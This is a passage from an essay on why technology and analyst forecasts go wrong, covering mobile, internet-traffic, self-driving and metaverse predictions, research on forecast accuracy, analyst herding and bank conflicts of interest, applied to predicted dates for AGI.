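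Companies hired and built for the growth they expected. According to *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006), employment in American telecommunications rose by 36 per cent between January 1996 and March 2001, before the bubble burst. Changes in regulation also encouraged the hiring, so the traffic claim doesn't explain all of it. Some analysts got the growth rate right. J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, working together and partly from Odlyzko's research, concluded that traffic was growing by close to 100 per cent a year, though their estimate is far less well known than the forecast of 900,000 phones.

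### Self-driving cars

In November 2013 Morgan Stanley published *Autonomous Cars*, which forecast that self-driving cars would arrive in four phases. Cars would first assist drivers, then take over some of the driving, and between about 2018 and 2022 become able to drive themselves completely. In the last phase, which the bank expected to take about two decades, every car would drive itself. This would save the United States $1.3 trillion a year through fewer accidents, lower fuel use and more time for drivers to work.

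On a loose definition, the third phase began on time. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. But these taxis ran in an area the company had mapped in detail, and in 2022 nobody could buy a car that drove itself wherever its owner wanted to go. Scoring the forecast therefore requires deciding what "completely" means, much as forecasting AGI requires deciding which tasks count.

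The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make badly wrong predictions of this kind when they confuse the time needed to demonstrate a technology with the time needed to put it to use. He writes that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A car that drives well in a demonstration can handle ordinary traffic, but before a company removes the driver, the car must also handle rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

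Between McKinsey's 2021 and 2023 surveys of people in the industry, the expected dates slipped by two to three years on average, and the later group expected driverless taxis on a large scale by 2030. The wait was therefore no shorter than before, whereas in the Metaculus forecasts that ARK Invest extrapolated, it kept shrinking. Extrapolating McKinsey's revisions in the same way would imply that driverless taxis never arrive on a large scale, which is just as hard to believe as ARK's extrapolation.

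### The metaverse

The metaverse is a loose name for shared virtual worlds in which people work, play and shop. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to signal its commitment to the idea. In March 2022 Citi estimated that the metaverse could be a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030. McKinsey's estimate, published that June, was up to $5 trillion.

Citi's total was so large partly because it counted people who would enter virtual worlds through phones, computers and game consoles, which gave up to five billion users. Counting only those with virtual or augmented reality headsets would have given about a billion. The total was also an estimate of the "total addressable market", meaning what sellers could earn if they reached everyone who might buy, and few industries come close to that.

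McKinsey built its $5 trillion estimate for the metaverse from uses such as shopping, education, advertising and games. Online shopping made up about half of the total. If someone buys a sofa in a virtual showroom instead of on a website, the sale counts towards the metaverse, even if the shop sells no more sofas than before.

The target year has not arrived, but the forecasts are almost certainly far too high. In 2024 Meta's virtual and augmented reality division had revenue of $2.1 billion and an operating loss of $17.7 billion. Roblox, which runs one of the most popular virtual worlds, had revenue of $3.6 billion. A broad definition would include many other companies, but together they would need hundreds of times the combined revenue of Roblox and Meta's division to reach even McKinsey's figure.

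### Treating the present as permanent

The early mobile forecasts were much too low, while the other three were too high or too early, so optimism can't be the whole explanation. In all four cases, forecasters assumed that the conditions of the time would last. In 1980, phones were heavy and expensive. In 1996, internet traffic had just grown a hundredfold. Self-driving cars had gone from failing a desert race in 2004 to driving on public roads by 2010, and the metaverse forecasts came out just after a pandemic had kept people at home and online.

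An analyst can check for this mistake by asking which conditions a forecast depends on and how long they have held. In the traffic case, they had held for two years. The check is less useful when a condition has held for a long time, because long-lived trends also end, and nobody can predict which ones will.

### What larger samples show

Four cases cannot show how often analysts are wrong. Writers repeat the 900,000 phones forecast because the number is absurd, but they rarely mention forecasts that were out by 10 per cent. A fair test needs forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out, ideally before anyone knows.

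In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues collected several hundred technology forecasts and tested whether nine characteristics, including the method, the time horizon and the type of publication, affected accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

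Since technology forecasts have been both too early and too late, the sensible way to correct a bank's AGI date is to widen the range around it without moving the midpoint. Adding ten years would make sense only if forecasts were usually ten years too early.

Farmer and Lafond (2016) estimated how wide the range should be in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using cost data for 53 technologies. They treated progress as a steady trend with random variation each year. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data and extends it for τ years, the typical error is about

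K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

on a logarithmic scale, where K is the typical size of the yearly variation. The τ inside the root comes from the random variation still to come. The τ² ÷ m comes from having misjudged the trend, an error that grows every year the forecaster extends it.

Suppose K is 0.2, which means progress typically differs from the trend by about 20 per cent in a year. With five years of data, the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.9 after five and 3 after ten. With twenty years of data, the factor after ten years is only 2.2. Most records that people extend to forecast AI are short. METR's task lengths, for example, go back only to 2019. The formula also assumes the underlying trend stays the same, so it would have given much too narrow a range for internet traffic in 1996.

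Gartner bases its forecasts on a fixed pattern, the Hype Cycle, rather than a trend. Its charts show technologies rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing towards everyday use, with an estimate of how many years each will take to reach the mainstream. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on the charts. He found that about a quarter appeared in only one year and that very few moved through the stages in the way the curve shows. In 2024 The Economist estimated that about a fifth of technologies follow the full path and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

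Some of the missing technologies may have succeeded under another name, since Gartner changes its labels and moves subjects between charts. Even so, an investor shouldn't assume that a technology in the trough will recover. Telecoms famously recovered from its crash because people eventually used the fibre, but the metaverse may not recover.

### Five-year forecasts of company profits

The largest body of evidence about analysts' forecasts concerns company profits. Stock analysts estimate how fast a company's earnings will grow over the next three to five years, and researchers can compare thousands of these estimates with the growth that followed.

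Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, asked whether fast-growing companies keep growing fast. If growth were pure luck, half of all companies would beat the median in any one year, and

(1 ÷ 2)⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

would beat it five years in a row. Long runs of above-median earnings growth were hardly more common than that. Analysts' long-term forecasts were too optimistic and did little to identify which companies would grow.

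*Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (La Porta, 1996) found that investors lost by trusting analysts' growth forecasts, because the shares with the highest expected growth did much worse over the following year than those with the lowest. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with data from 1981 to 2015. The tenth of shares analysts were most optimistic about returned an average of 3 per cent in the next year, compared with 15 per cent for the tenth they were most pessimistic about.

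Bordalo and colleagues explain this by the way analysts react to recent growth. Suppose 10 companies in every 1,000 will become giants. Six of the 10 grow fast when young, and so do 99 of the other 990. Fast growth really is a good sign, because it raises a company's chance of becoming a giant from 1 per cent to

6 ÷ (6 + 99) ≈ 6 per cent.

But an analyst who sees a fast-growing company thinks of Google, which also grew fast, and may put the chance that the company will become another Google at 25 per cent. Fast growth is real evidence, but she gives it too much weight. The internet traffic forecasters made much the same mistake with two years of extraordinary growth.

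These studies cover companies rather than technologies, and a technology can keep improving after the companies that sell it stop growing. They are therefore better evidence about forecasts of OpenAI's 2030 revenue than about the year AGI arrives. Analysts have also made the opposite mistake, repeatedly underestimating spending on AI.

### Why analysts stay close to one another

Analysts also have career reasons to agree with their colleagues. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts, even when these were no less accurate than other people's. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones did.

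An analyst who privately expects AGI in 2045 while everyone else writes 2030 faces the same incentives. If she publishes 2030 and is wrong, her competitors will be wrong too, and clients will have nobody better to turn to. She would lose that protection by publishing 2045, so she would need to be very confident to do it. The agreement that Dubach found among ten large banks may therefore conceal a wider range of private opinions.

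Agreement about next quarter's sales can be harmless, since analysts all read the same company accounts, but there are no comparable accounts for AGI.

### Banking relationships

In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) tested whether banking business affects analysts' research. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee, and its analysts often recommend the shares soon afterwards. Michaely and Womack compared these recommendations with those of analysts at other banks, for companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did worse than those that other analysts recommended, before, during and after the recommendation.

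A bank might honestly think more highly of its clients, having chosen to work with them. To allow for this, Michaely and Womack also looked at the same banks' recommendations of companies that other banks had underwritten. Those recommendations performed better, which suggests that the problem was the banks' relationship with their clients and not the analysts' skill.

The telecoms and internet boom made the conflict a public scandal. In April 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle American regulators' charges over biased research. They had to separate analysts from investment bankers, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and fund independent research for their clients. Jack Grubman, the telecoms analyst at Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry without admitting or denying the charges.

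The rules seem to have helped. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms, analysts whose bank had business with a company were no longer more likely to issue an optimistic recommendation, but were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. Few notes explain why a client's data centre will lose money, for example, so readers have reason to pay more attention to what a bank does not publish.

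Researchers disagree about how much this bias costs investors. Michaely and Womack found that share prices did not fully allow for it, while Agrawal and Chen, whose 2008 study linked conflicts of interest to optimism, found that investors did discount conflicted advice. Clients who know who pays a bank can discount its recommendations fairly easily, but a 2030 date for AGI is harder to discount because it favours no particular company.

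### When accuracy pays

Analysts who defend their profession can point out that clients, employers and regulators all reward accuracy, but employers also reward optimism. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) that accurate forecasters were more likely to move to prestigious firms, and that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were more likely to do so. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts who covered companies their own bank had underwritten, and for analysts in general during the internet bubble.

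The rewards work best when results come quickly. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, found that conflicts of interest had no measurable effect on the accuracy or bias of quarterly earnings forecasts. But in long-term growth forecasts, analysts were more optimistic the more their employer depended on trading commissions. The same analysts, at the same firms, were apparently more careful when clients would see the result within three months.

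An analyst who covers fifteen companies makes sixty quarterly forecasts a year, enough for clients to tell skill from luck within a few years. If she also forecasts AGI by 2030, clients get only one result, several years later, when she may have changed jobs. A research house could also publish what it expects to see each year on the way to AGI, with probabilities. Clients could then check her forecasts every year, so her reputation would depend on them well before 2030.

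### Deutsche Bank's review of failed predictions

In September 2026 Deutsche Bank published a review of failed technology predictions. It found many forecasts that had looked convincing but proved too pessimistic or too optimistic, according to El Colombiano. The review appeared while prominent researchers and industry figures were calling for slower AI development, and the bank used it to question how many of the expected benefits of AI companies would actually see.

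The review is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it collects only failed predictions, so a reader cannot use it to work out how likely the next one is to fail. The predictions also erred in both directions, so they are no more a reason to doubt AI's economic effects than to doubt the skeptics.

A few weeks later the bank published its report on superintelligence around 2030. Calling that a scenario, and making an investment case that doesn't depend on it, was consistent with the review. But scenarios can be persuasive in their own way, because details make a story easier to imagine. In Cox's version, the most powerful AI models run on ordinary phones, decide for themselves what needs doing, and control robots that refit an entire factory overnight, according to Finance.ua. Each detail makes the scenario more vivid and less likely. If a client gives each of these three developments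 a 60 per cent chance, and they are independent, the chance of all three is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22 per cent.

The developments are probably not independent, since very capable AI would make all of them more likely. The true chance of all of them happening would therefore be higher, but it could not exceed 60 per cent, the chance of each one happening.
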